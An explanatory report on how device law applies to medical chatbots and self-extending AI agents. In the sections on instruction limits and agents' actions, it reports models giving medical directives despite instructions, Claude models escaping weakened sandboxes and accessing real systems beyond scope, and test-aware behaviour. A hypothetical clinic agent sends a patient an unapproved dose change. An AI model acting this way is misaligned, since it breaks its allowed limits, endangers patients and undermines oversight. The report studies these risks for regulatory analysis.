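Freyer and colleagues tested the chatbot with three invented cases, and two physicians assessed the answers. In one case, the user had chest pain, shortness of breath, anxiety and nausea after just returning from a long flight. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. It did not mention a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal and needs immediate care. The physicians judged the advice inappropriate in all three cases.

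Three conversations cannot show how often the app gave dangerous advice, and GPT-4 is much weaker than current models. The researchers also chose the app as an extreme example. But the app's status as a device does not depend on its accuracy. The company presented the chatbot as a doctor and had it offer diagnoses and treatment plans, which is a medical purpose under any of the three legal systems.

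This argument is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot whose maker does not call it a doctor. Anil and colleagues classify models by intended purpose, so a model intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is probably a device, while one intended for general health information may not be. Under the EU test, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT matters a great deal, and the product has many non-medical uses. If frequent use for medical questions were enough to make a product a device, search engines would already be devices.

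Those who favour lighter regulation also argue, as Freyer and colleagues summarise, that device rules are poorly suited to software that changes quickly, and that they slow progress and put developers at a disadvantage against competitors in less regulated countries. Patients could also lose a useful explanation. Someone who receives a confusing test result on a Friday evening may have no doctor to ask until Monday. A chatbot that refused to discuss the result might protect them from a wrong answer, or it might leave them relying on a worse source.

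The evidence on the quality of chatbots' medical answers is mixed and dated. Anil and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that gave patients information, and concluded that they did well on general topics but struggled with specialised ones and often cited unreliable sources. All 24 studies tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4 or earlier versions, so they are a poor guide to what chatbots tell patients today. Better answers would strengthen the case for allowing access, but they would not change the legal question, because being accurate does not stop a product from being diagnostic.

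ChatGPT Health is a harder case than "AI Doctor" or ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI disclaims diagnosis and treatment, but it built a feature for importing medical records, which a general-purpose chatbot does not need. The FDA can consider that design choice as evidence of intent. The Airlock delegates' reasoning about Nu also applies, because a chatbot that reads someone's own blood results no longer gives everyone the same information. In the EU, the outcome would depend more on whether OpenAI's instructions and advertising describe using those records to manage a condition. The case for calling ChatGPT Health a device is therefore stronger in the US than in the EU, although Makary's comments suggest the FDA is in no hurry to make that case.

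Freyer and colleagues favour a middle course in which regulators create a workable route to approval for these applications. They also note that a regulator could choose not to enforce the rules against some types of application. Their proposals include a clear intended purpose, limits on what the product will answer, and testing suited to its tasks. A symptom checker could meet these conditions much more easily than a product meant to discuss anything.

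Delegates at the MHRA workshop saw such limits as a commercial problem, because a regulated health app that declines questions outside its validated purpose may lose users to a general chatbot that answers them. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated products. That would remove the unfair competition, but someone would have to separate medical advice from health information in millions of conversations, and the delegates had already had trouble doing so for a single blood test. Until someone solves that problem, a company that states a precise medical purpose has to pay to prove its product works, even though its patients can take the same question to a chatbot whose maker has stated no medical purpose.

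## How do agents come to act beyond their stated purpose, and do limits hold?

A chatbot usually goes beyond its stated purpose because a user asks it for something else. An agent can also do so without being asked, because it chooses the steps it takes toward a goal, and one of those steps may fall outside that purpose.

### From a goal to an action

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks the Personal Health Agent, a system that analyses data from wearable devices, "Am I getting more fit recently?" The agent plans to select the past three months of activity data, calculate the average running speed for each week and fit a trend. The user never said that fitness means running speed or that "recently" means three months, so the agent had to assume both before it could start.

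The appointment agent has to do the same when a receptionist tells it to fill tomorrow's ten o'clock slot sensibly:

1. **Receive the goal.** The receptionist's sentence goes into the model's input, along with the maker's standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. **Split the goal into subtasks.** The agent plans to find the waiting patients, choose one and send an offer.
3. **Pick or write a tool.** The calendar lists the waiting patients but can't put them in order, so the agent writes a short program that can.
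4. **Act.** The agent runs the program and messages the patient at the top of the list.
5. **Read the result.** The patient replies that ten o'clock is too early.
6. **Revise.** The agent offers the slot to the next patient, or changes the program to take preferred times into account.

A scheduling agent stays within its purpose if its program sorts patients by how long they have waited, but it is doing triage if the program sorts them by the symptoms in their records. A receptionist who sees only the filled slot can't tell which method the program used.

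### Where the task can widen

Vague goals are probably the most common reason agents act beyond their stated purpose. An agent told to fill an appointment slot "sensibly" has to choose a criterion, and a model trained on a lot of medical text may well choose a medical one. The instruction "Offer the slot to whoever has waited longest" leaves it much less choice.

A manufacturer that lists "runs code" among its agent's functions has said very little about what the agent will do, because the same code tool can count empty appointment slots or estimate someone's risk of kidney failure. Xu and colleagues describe agents that turn a doctor's request into database queries or Python code, and warn that a mistake in the code can select the wrong patients.

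If the agent saves its sorting program, it may reuse it for a different job. Suppose it names the program "prioritise patients", and the clinic later asks it to clear a backlog of repeat prescriptions. The agent reuses the program because it worked last time, so a patient's symptoms now affect how soon they get their tablets.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Some pathology systems use a supervising agent that looks at a low-resolution view of a tissue slide and sends helper agents to examine particular regions. A helper works from what the supervisor passes on. If the appointment agent asks a helper which of four patients is most urgent, and leaves out its own instruction to avoid medical judgements, the helper has no reason to refuse.

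The clinic can widen the task without changing the agent. Its IT department might connect the agent to the laboratory system so that it can see when results are due. If the connection also accepts orders, the agent has a tool that its maker may never have tested it with.

Users can also lead an agent beyond its stated purpose by asking for more and more. A receptionist might ask a scheduling agent whether a patient with chest pain can wait until Thursday, then what to tell the patient, and then whether he should take an aspirin. This is closer to off-label use than the other cases are because a person chooses the new task, but a receptionist, unlike a doctor prescribing off-label, has no medical training.

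The clinic can deal with some of these causes by wording its goals precisely and checking new connections before making them. Programs that the agent writes itself are harder to control because the developer can't test them before sale, as it can with a fixed tool.

There is little evidence so far on how often any of this happens in working clinics. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources published up to June 2025, only 12 of which dealt with medical agents in the strict sense. Those 12 suggested that multi-step work, outside tools and lasting memory may amplify errors, since a wrong result at one step can become the input to the next. Xu and colleagues found that research on healthcare agents still consists largely of benchmarks and controlled evaluations.

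### How agents make and keep tools

An agent can save what it has learned as a skill or as a tool. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a skill describes a procedure, while a tool is code the agent can run. "Read the latest clinical note before ranking anyone" would be a skill, and the sorting program is a tool.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes four steps in how agents make and use their own tools. They create a tool, select it from a collection, refine it in response to feedback, and reuse it, possibly for a new task. Developers build agents this way because nobody can supply every tool in advance. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) presents self-made tools as a way to solve "complex problems not envisioned by their initial designers". This is attractive in research, but a statement of intended use is supposed to guarantee almost the opposite,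 that an agent will keep to the uses its designers planned for.

The tools agents make for themselves also tend to be more general than the task that prompted them. CREATOR, a system from 2023, separates making a tool from using it. In the survey's example, it writes a function that averages temperatures over any number of days, then applies it to a particular city and period. A human programmer would do the same because general code is easier to reuse, but it leaves the agent able to calculate averages that its task didn't require.

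Two other systems from 2023 established much of the approach. Voyager explored the video game Minecraft, wrote JavaScript programs for things it had learned to do, and added them to a library. "Large Language Models as Tool Makers" split the work between two models to save money. A powerful model makes a tool once and a cheaper model uses it many times, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026).

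By 2025 developers were building agents that make their own tools for professional work. Live-SWE-agent, which fixes reported software problems, starts with little more than a command line, then writes and improves its own tools for editing and searching code as it works. STELLA creates tools during biomedical research, according to the *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026). Alita, a more general system, packages its new tools in a standard format for connecting models to outside services.

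Sources differ on how long such tools last. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses its tools in later steps of the same repair, and *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) calls them "typically ephemeral". But *ReCreate* (2026) lists Live-SWE-agent among systems that reuse their tools across tasks. In a clinic, a bad sorting program that is discarded once the slot is filled would affect one decision, while one kept in a library could be reused months later in unrelated work.

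Some of the 2026 designs keep new tools for later use. The system in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator* writes tools as it needs them, and later tidies its collection by merging, sorting and deleting tools. *CacheRouter* (2026) describes a system that can turn newly built skills into reusable tools without changing the list of tools its main model sees, because changing that list would waste stored computation. An inspector who compared that list before and after a tool was added would find no difference, even though the system could now do more.

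According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, a new tool is often "a brittle script, not a reliable function", so the agent has to improve it through trial and error. This works best when the agent can find out that it has made a mistake. A coding agent can run the software's tests. Alita-G, which keeps tools that have succeeded, relies on known correct answers. But a clinic rarely has a correct answer for which patient should have got the ten o'clock slot, so a program that ranks patients badly could run for months without producing an error.

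It can also be hard to tell how much a system gains from its new tools. SIGA, a 2026 system that helps a coding model work with a simulator, revises its instructions, memory and skills together, but its developers switched off the use of skills in their main comparison. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* therefore attributes the improvement to better content in the existing set-up, not to added tools.

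*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that individually safe tools can be dangerous in combination. In the clinic, a program that reads symptoms and another that messages patients might each be acceptable, but together they could tell someone with a worsening infection that the appointment can wait. The paper also warns that selection can eliminate safety tools. If an agent keeps whichever tools finish jobs fastest, a tool that stops to ask a nurse will rank poorly.

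### Can an instruction keep a model to its purpose?

The easiest way to limit a model is to tell it what not to do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether this works for medical advice, using 2024 versions of two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, and that the FDA had not authorised it because it did not meet the criteria for a device. They also told it that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

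The scenarios covered cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, the model received a question about preventive care and then an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Another message pressed the model to break its rules. The researchers ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with a longer instruction containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

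| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with either instruction | 100% | 52% |
| After pressure, with the short instruction | 80% | 36% |
| After pressure, with the 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies. Under pressure, the rate with the examples was somewhat lower for GPT-4 and twice as high for Llama-3. Each figure is based on only 25 answers, so some of this may be chance, but one would not expect these results if the models had simply needed a clearer explanation of the rule.

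The models arguably did the right thing in many of these cases. If someone has collapsed, advice to call an ambulance and prepare for CPR is more useful than a reminder about the FDA's criteria. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, though this is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for an opioid overdose. But a regulator that reviews a product for one purpose needs it to keep to that purpose even when something else looks more helpful, and the instruction did not achieve this. The researchers concluded that developers need new ways to confine a model to an approved use without losing its flexibility.

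The emergency answers would probably still count as device-like, because the FDA's January 2026 guidance continues to treat software for time-critical decisions as a device. The rates are a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable than GPT-4 and Llama-3. The study also tested only written instructions, with no filter or restriction on what users could ask, and it tested chatbots' answers, not agents' actions.

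Emergencies are also the hardest case for such an instruction, since obeying it means withholding help from someone who may die. Both models followed the rule in all their final answers about preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer before replacing it with a refusal. Most of a scheduling agent's work would resemble preventive care more than cardiac arrest, but the receptionist's question about chest pain is the kind that would make the instruction hard to follow.

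### How often do current agents exceed their limits?

The most detailed recent figures on agents' actions come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they mostly concern software and cybersecurity. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system where an agent is supposed to have access only to what its developer has chosen. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes they had deliberately weakened, with something outside each sandbox that would have helped the model finish the task. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

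Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often a model in a weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it, which seems to be a narrower measure. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. These figures are compatible with the higher ones from O’Rahilly and Kaviani if models often look outside the sandbox but seldom use what they find there.

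These tests deliberately tempt the model, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored. But an agent may need many completions for one task. Suppose the appointment agent fills 6,000 slots a day across 300 clinics and uses ten completions per slot. If the same rate applied, it could take just under six unwanted actions a day.

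In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the AI model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

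Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

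Both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases, and a clinic would not normally buy a model without them. The configuration mistake is more relevant to clinics. The people running those tests relied on a limit that did not exist, and a clinic could easily do the same if it wrongly believed its laboratory connection was read-only.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, because they can often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The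 sandbox rates are too low if the model is more careful during tests, but they could be too high if it treats a weak sandbox as a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

Limits worked fairly well in the sandbox experiments. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. They also tested a mechanism that checks an agent's actions before they run. Even after a 96 per cent reduction, a model that started at one case in three would still reach outside about once in 75.

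Telling the model the rules helped here but failed in the medical emergencies, perhaps because the newer models follow instructions better. The sandbox rule is also clearer than "Do not direct a professional's judgement", because a file is either inside the sandbox or outside it, while people disagree about where medical advice begins even when they are looking at a single blood test. It would therefore be risky to assume that an instruction against triage will work as well as an instruction to stay inside a folder.

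### Doing more within a goal, or choosing a new one

Companies often call their agents autonomous, but the international standard on AI terminology defines that word narrowly. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) reserves it for a system that can change "its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention, control or oversight". This is the highest level in the standard. A system that runs without human help under specified conditions, such as a fire alarm, is automated. One that works under outside control or oversight is "heteronomous".

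Many other definitions leave the goal to people. The German research institute bidt's *Autonomous systems* notes that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others on this point. *ASTELD* (2026) defines an agent as pursuing goals that a user has specified. It places OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can break down a complex goal and carry it out from start to finish, at up to the fourth of five levels of autonomy. At the fourth of the five levels in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), people still set the goals and constraints but no longer approve individual actions. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at the first three levels.

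Even the top levels of these scales mean different things. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the highest level is a system that performs all tasks without oversight, whether or not it chooses its own goals. On a scale in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), the highest level is a system that can modify or replicate itself. A manufacturer's statement that its agent is not fully autonomous is therefore not very informative unless the manufacturer names the scale.

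Current agents come closest to the ISO/IEC description when they change their domain of use. For example, the appointment agent moves from administration into medicine when it writes a program that ranks patients by their symptoms. One could object that this changes only the agent's actual domain, because the manufacturer sets the intended one. On that reading, hardly any agent could meet this part of the definition unless its manufacturer let it define its own purpose. Whether the change makes the agent a different device in law is a separate question.

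Whether the agent meets the oversight condition depends more on how the clinic uses it than on the model. If a receptionist approves every message, the agent is plainly heteronomous. If the same agent works overnight, with nobody reading its logs or able to stop it in time, it is much closer to the standard's highest level.

The evidence that agents choose new goals is weaker. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as able to form goals and adapt their objectives, but whether they do depends largely on what counts as a goal. When the appointment agent splits up a task, it sets itself several small goals, all of which serve the one the receptionist gave it. In monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the unwanted actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. This is a developer's report on its own model, and monitoring can miss things,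 but it fits the idea that agents overreach mostly while doing what someone asked.

An agent that chose a new goal would behave differently. Suppose the appointment agent has filled every slot and then starts searching patients' records for missed diagnoses because that would be good for them. Nobody asked for this and it doesn't help with scheduling, so a developer could reasonably treat it as a defect and try to remove it. Ranking patients by symptoms to fill a slot is harder to remove, because it comes from the same ability to choose suitable means that made the clinic buy an agent. A patient with chest pain who ends up lower on the list waits just as long whether the agent was filling a slot or pursuing a goal of its own.

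## When an agent gives itself a new tool or task, is it still the same device?

Device law has rules for products that change after sale, but they assume that the manufacturer plans each change. An agent that writes its own programs can change what it does during use, and its manufacturer may never find out.

Take a hypothetical case. A company sells clinics a fuller version of the appointment agent, which arranges appointments and drafts visit summaries for a doctor to check. The agent can read patients' records, run code and send messages. One clinic tells it to make sure that patients with diabetes don't miss their check-ups. Over the next few weeks, the agent does four things that nobody at the company planned:

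1. It writes a script that lists patients who have missed a blood test.
2. It extends the script to estimate the patients' kidney function from earlier results and rank them by urgency.
3. It drafts a lower dose of metformin for a patient whose kidneys seem to be getting worse. Metformin is a diabetes drug that doctors often reduce when the kidneys work poorly.
4. It messages the patient with the new dose.

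### When a US software change needs a new 510(k)

Under FDA rules, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Changes that only improve cybersecurity, or only return the software to its cleared specification, usually don't need one. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the manufacturer will probably have to file if a software change does any of the following:

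- creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control
- requires a new or altered safeguard against serious harm
- could significantly affect how the device performs its intended clinical task

If none of these applies, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the update. A company will probably have to file even for an improvement, if the software change gets much better results for patients. It also has to file when its tests succeed, if the change could have had a significant effect.

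The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous update. A series of small changes can therefore require a filing even if no single change would. This rule would be useful for agents because fairly small steps, such as going from a ranked list to a draft dose, could add up to a large change, such as going from booking appointments to adjusting a patient's medicine.

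However, the rule applies only to products that are already devices. The clinic agent started as administrative software, so the company has no clearance to update. If the company later intends the agent to perform a device function, it must make a first submission to the FDA, and it can't legally sell the agent for that function until the FDA authorises it.

American quality rules also require device manufacturers to review, approve and document design changes, including those that need no filing. A company can do this for a monthly update. If 300 clinics each had an agent that wrote two scripts a day, the company would have to review 600 scripts a day, and it might not know they existed.

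### Changes in the EU and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a manufacturer whose device needs assessment by a notified body agrees with that body on how to handle changes. According to RAPS's textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, the manufacturer must submit a planned change, including one to the intended purpose, for approval if it may affect the device's conformity with the safety and performance requirements or its conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether the changed device still meets the law and records its conclusions in a supplementary report.

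EU law gives no precise test for when a change is significant. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the official guidance covers only older certificates during the transition to the MDR. For other devices, the answer depends mainly on the notified body and the manufacturer's quality system. A manufacturer of a Class I device usually has no notified body to ask, so it decides alone. The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the MDR.

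RAPS gives the example of software that a manufacturer sells to detect frontotemporal dementia. If the software evolves in use to detect dementia with Lewy bodies as well, RAPS considers this a new intended purpose that needs a new conformity assessment. This makes sense if the manufacturer designed the software to evolve that way or began to advertise the new ability. It is harder to defend if the software evolved unexpectedly, because nothing in the manufacturer's own material would have changed.

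British device regulations still follow the structure of the older EU directives. A manufacturer that needs an approved body must tell it about planned substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of products the system covers. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and the Canadian regulator jointly published principles for planned changes to AI devices. Under these principles, anticipated changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, but the principles do not by themselves let a manufacturer bypass its approved body. When an agent writes an unplanned script, the company has nothing to submit before the script runs, so the script fits poorly with both the regulations and the principles.

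### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers of AI devices have tended to freeze their models at authorisation, partly because each significant update could require another filing. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, notes that marketed devices are generally still locked. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to make updates easier by letting the FDA authorise certain changes in advance.

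Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* does not require a new filing for a change that is consistent with the manufacturer's authorised plan. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Other manufacturers can use only the version before those changes as a predicate. This prevents successive devices from moving ever further from anything the FDA has reviewed.

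The latest guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It asks for the same three parts as the previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which explains them as follows:

- **Description of modifications:** the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards. It also states whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way.
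- **Modification protocol:** the manufacturer sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the criteria for passing the tests in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

In the 2024 version, the FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data, accepting scans from another make of scanner, and improving the device for a subgroup of its original patients. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its more specific indications for use. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, but suggests manufacturers set boundaries on them. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the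 device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

One example is Fibresolve, IMVARIA's software that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used the plan to make a second version. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on the first version if those details are missing.

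The plan required the new version to meet the original performance targets and perform no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6 per cent of cases, compared with 41.0 per cent for the old one, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 per cent of the other patients, compared with 86.6 per cent. These differences are small enough to be chance, and some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. They reused the patients from the study behind the original authorisation, which makes the comparison fair but gives less information about how the new version handles new patients. Even so, a PCCP suits this kind of change well, because the company itself chose the change, had correct diagnoses to test against, and kept the software's purpose the same.

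Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 devices had a plan. UpDoc's insulin product has one.

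The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to amend the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) would introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome this but point out that a plan can cover only changes the manufacturer anticipates when applying. They also note that the proposal does not address agentic systems.

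### What the IMDRF's 2026 draft adds

On 7 April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93). It gives manufacturers advice on every stage of an AI device's life, from planning to retirement. The IMDRF states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and the draft leaves each country to decide which changes need approval.

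The IMDRF distinguishes two ways of adapting a device to a particular hospital. In customisation, the manufacturer picks from settings it has already validated. In localisation, it retrains the model on local data. A PCCP can cover both in countries that allow such plans. The IMDRF also wants manufacturers to track which version each site is running and to be able to restore an earlier one. A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model should find out how often the supplier updates it, because an update could make the device perform worse.

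For devices that keep learning, the IMDRF advises manufacturers to monitor changes in the device as well as its accuracy. For generative devices, it suggests monitoring whether people repurpose them, misuse them, or go beyond the intended use. A manufacturer might log prompts and responses, look for chains of prompts that get around a restriction, and send risky cases to a person for review. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for monitoring but may depend on the hospital for much of the data.

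This is good advice, but it falls short in the case of the clinic agent. The clinic's only prompt was a request about check-ups, which would look harmless in a log. To notice the kidney ranking, the company would have to log the scripts the agent wrote and the tools it called. N93 has no section on agents that write their own tools, and it is addressed to manufacturers of medical devices, while the company says it is not one.

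### Is a script a change to the device at all?

The company might argue that the agent's scripts are outputs, not changes to the product. A spreadsheet program doesn't become a different program when an accountant types in a new formula, and writing a script doesn't change the agent's underlying model or code.

This argument is reasonable for a script that the agent uses once and deletes. It is weaker for one that the agent saves, because the saved script affects how the agent handles the clinic's later requests. The script's purpose also matters. In the 2024 PCCP guidance, the FDA describes a software function as "a distinct purpose of the product". By that definition, a script that sorts appointments more quickly adds no function, but one that ranks patients by their kidney results does, even if it is only ten lines long.

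None of the change rules was written with scripts that an agent writes for itself in mind, so a regulator could reasonably decide either that such a script is a design change or that it isn't. Treating every script as a design change would be unworkable, but if no script counted, the agent could take on any medical task without the product ever being treated as changed. A more sensible test would be whether the script gives the agent a new purpose or a new way to cause serious harm.

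### The clinic agent, step by step

The legal position would be clearest if the company had designed these functions and sold them openly. The table shows the estimated classes in that case. The actual classes would depend on the exact wording of the purpose and on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Function | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List missed blood tests | Not a device; no filing | Not a device; no filing | Not a device; no filing |
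| Estimate kidney function and rank patients for a receptionist | Device, probably Class II; 510(k) or De Novo | Class IIa or higher; notified body | Class IIa if decisive for a diagnosis, with an approved body; otherwise probably Class I |
| Draft a dose change for a doctor | Excluded if the doctor can check the basis and the other conditions are met; otherwise probably Class II | Class IIa or higher; notified body | Device, probably Class I or IIa |
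| Send the dose change to the patient | Device, probably Class II; probably De Novo | Class IIa or higher, and Class III if a wrong dose could kill; notified body | Device, probably Class I or IIa, with more evidence needed |

In the hypothetical case, the company neither designed nor sold any of these functions, so it is also unclear whose intention each step reflects.

The script lists missed tests by comparing the tests doctors ordered with the results that came back, which is clerical work. The clinic asked for help with check-ups and the company sold administrative software, so the script matches what both intended. If the agent instead decided which tests each patient should have had, it would be giving clinical advice, but a doctor could still check that advice against a published guideline.

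Estimating kidney function might, on its own, stay outside American device law, because doctors use published formulas for it and a doctor who saw the formula and the blood result could check the answer. Ranking patients is different because a receptionist acts on the ranking, and the law's exclusion for decision support covers only recommendations to health care professionals.

Nobody at the company intended the ranking. The FDA could point to the agent's access to records and its ability to run code, but both have ordinary administrative uses. The FDA would have a stronger case if the company learned that agents in many clinics were ranking patients and did nothing. EU and British regulators would probably not treat the ranking as a new intended purpose, because the company neither planned nor advertised it.

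When an agent drafts a dose change, the function could qualify for the American exclusion if the reader is a doctor who sees the proposed dose beside the kidney results and the guideline behind it. If the agent gives only one option, the FDA intends to overlook this only when no other option is clinically appropriate. A further danger is that the agent might put the new dose into a visit summary, and a busy doctor might sign it, assuming that it records a decision made during the visit. The company sells visit summaries as a function, so it could hardly say that they were outside its intention, but it could still say that it never meant them to contain new treatment advice.

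**Messaging the patient.** The agent has given treatment advice directly to a patient, which the FDA considers a device function, and no professional has reviewed the advice. The company supplied the messaging tool for appointment reminders, so its intention is no clearer than before, although the potential harm is greatest here. UpDoc's product is a poor predicate because it covers insulin under a plan set by a clinician, so a company that wanted to sell this function would probably need a De Novo classification.

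The position would be different if the agent had started as a device. Suppose the FDA had cleared it to estimate kidney function for doctors. The company would need a new authorisation to have it draft and send dose changes, because that would be a major change to the intended use and would create a new risk of serious harm. In the EU and Great Britain, the company would have to take the change to its notified or approved body, if the device's class required one. If the agent added the function by itself, the company would probably still be responsible for correcting a device that no longer matched its specification.

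### Who is the manufacturer of a tool the agent wrote?

Someone has to make these filings, and the law is written on the assumption that every device has a manufacturer. The manufacturer of the kidney script could be the developer of the underlying model, the company that sells the agent, or the clinic. The script may also have no manufacturer.

The model's developer is the least likely, because it supplied only a general-purpose model and may have no way of knowing that the script exists.

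The company that sells the agent is a better candidate. It chose to combine access to patient records with the ability to run code and send messages, and it can withdraw any of these tools from every clinic at once. If the agent is already a device, the company is its manufacturer and has to deal with foreseeable misuse. Otherwise, the company becomes a device manufacturer only when the law attributes a medical purpose to the agent.

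The clinic gave the instruction and uses the result. Article 16 of the MDR puts the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a marketed device's intended purpose or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. RAPS explains that there is an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its purpose, but a ranking of all the clinic's diabetic patients would not qualify. However, Article 16 applies only to devices, and the agent was not one when the clinic bought it. Even if the agent had been certified, the clinic could say that it had modified nothing and had only asked for help with check-ups. That defence would be much weaker if its staff had read the script and made it part of their routine.

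A clinic that adopted the script in this way might instead be making its own device. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts health institutions from most of the regulation for devices they make and use themselves, provided they don't make them on an industrial scale. The institution can't transfer the device to another organisation, and there must be no equivalent on the market that meets its patients' needs. It must also document the device's design, performance and intended purpose, and publish a declaration about it. A clinic could do all this for a script its own staff had written, but it can't document one it doesn't know about, and a small practice may not have anyone who could check the code.

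The Commission's proposal would relax Article 5(5) by letting institutions share their devices in some circumstances and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. Freyer and colleagues worry that a hospital could then put a commercial developer's software into service under the hospital's own responsibility, and the software would reach patients without a conformity assessment by the developer. Agents could make this easier, because a company could sell 300 clinics an agent that reliably writes nearly the same kidney script, then claim that each clinic had made its own device.

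Great Britain has generally not applied its market rules to devices that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients, because the hospital doesn't place them on the market. American law exempts custom devices, but the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* limits the exemption to devices created or modified to comply with an individual physician's order, and no physician ordered the script. In practice, the FDA would probably have little interest in a clinic that used a script internally without selling it.

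The kidney script will often have no manufacturer, because the definitions require a device to have a medical purpose that belongs to a person or a company. The agent can't hold the legal duties itself. A clinic that wants to know who would investigate a wrong ranking should settle this in its contract with the seller, because device law may not make anyone responsible.

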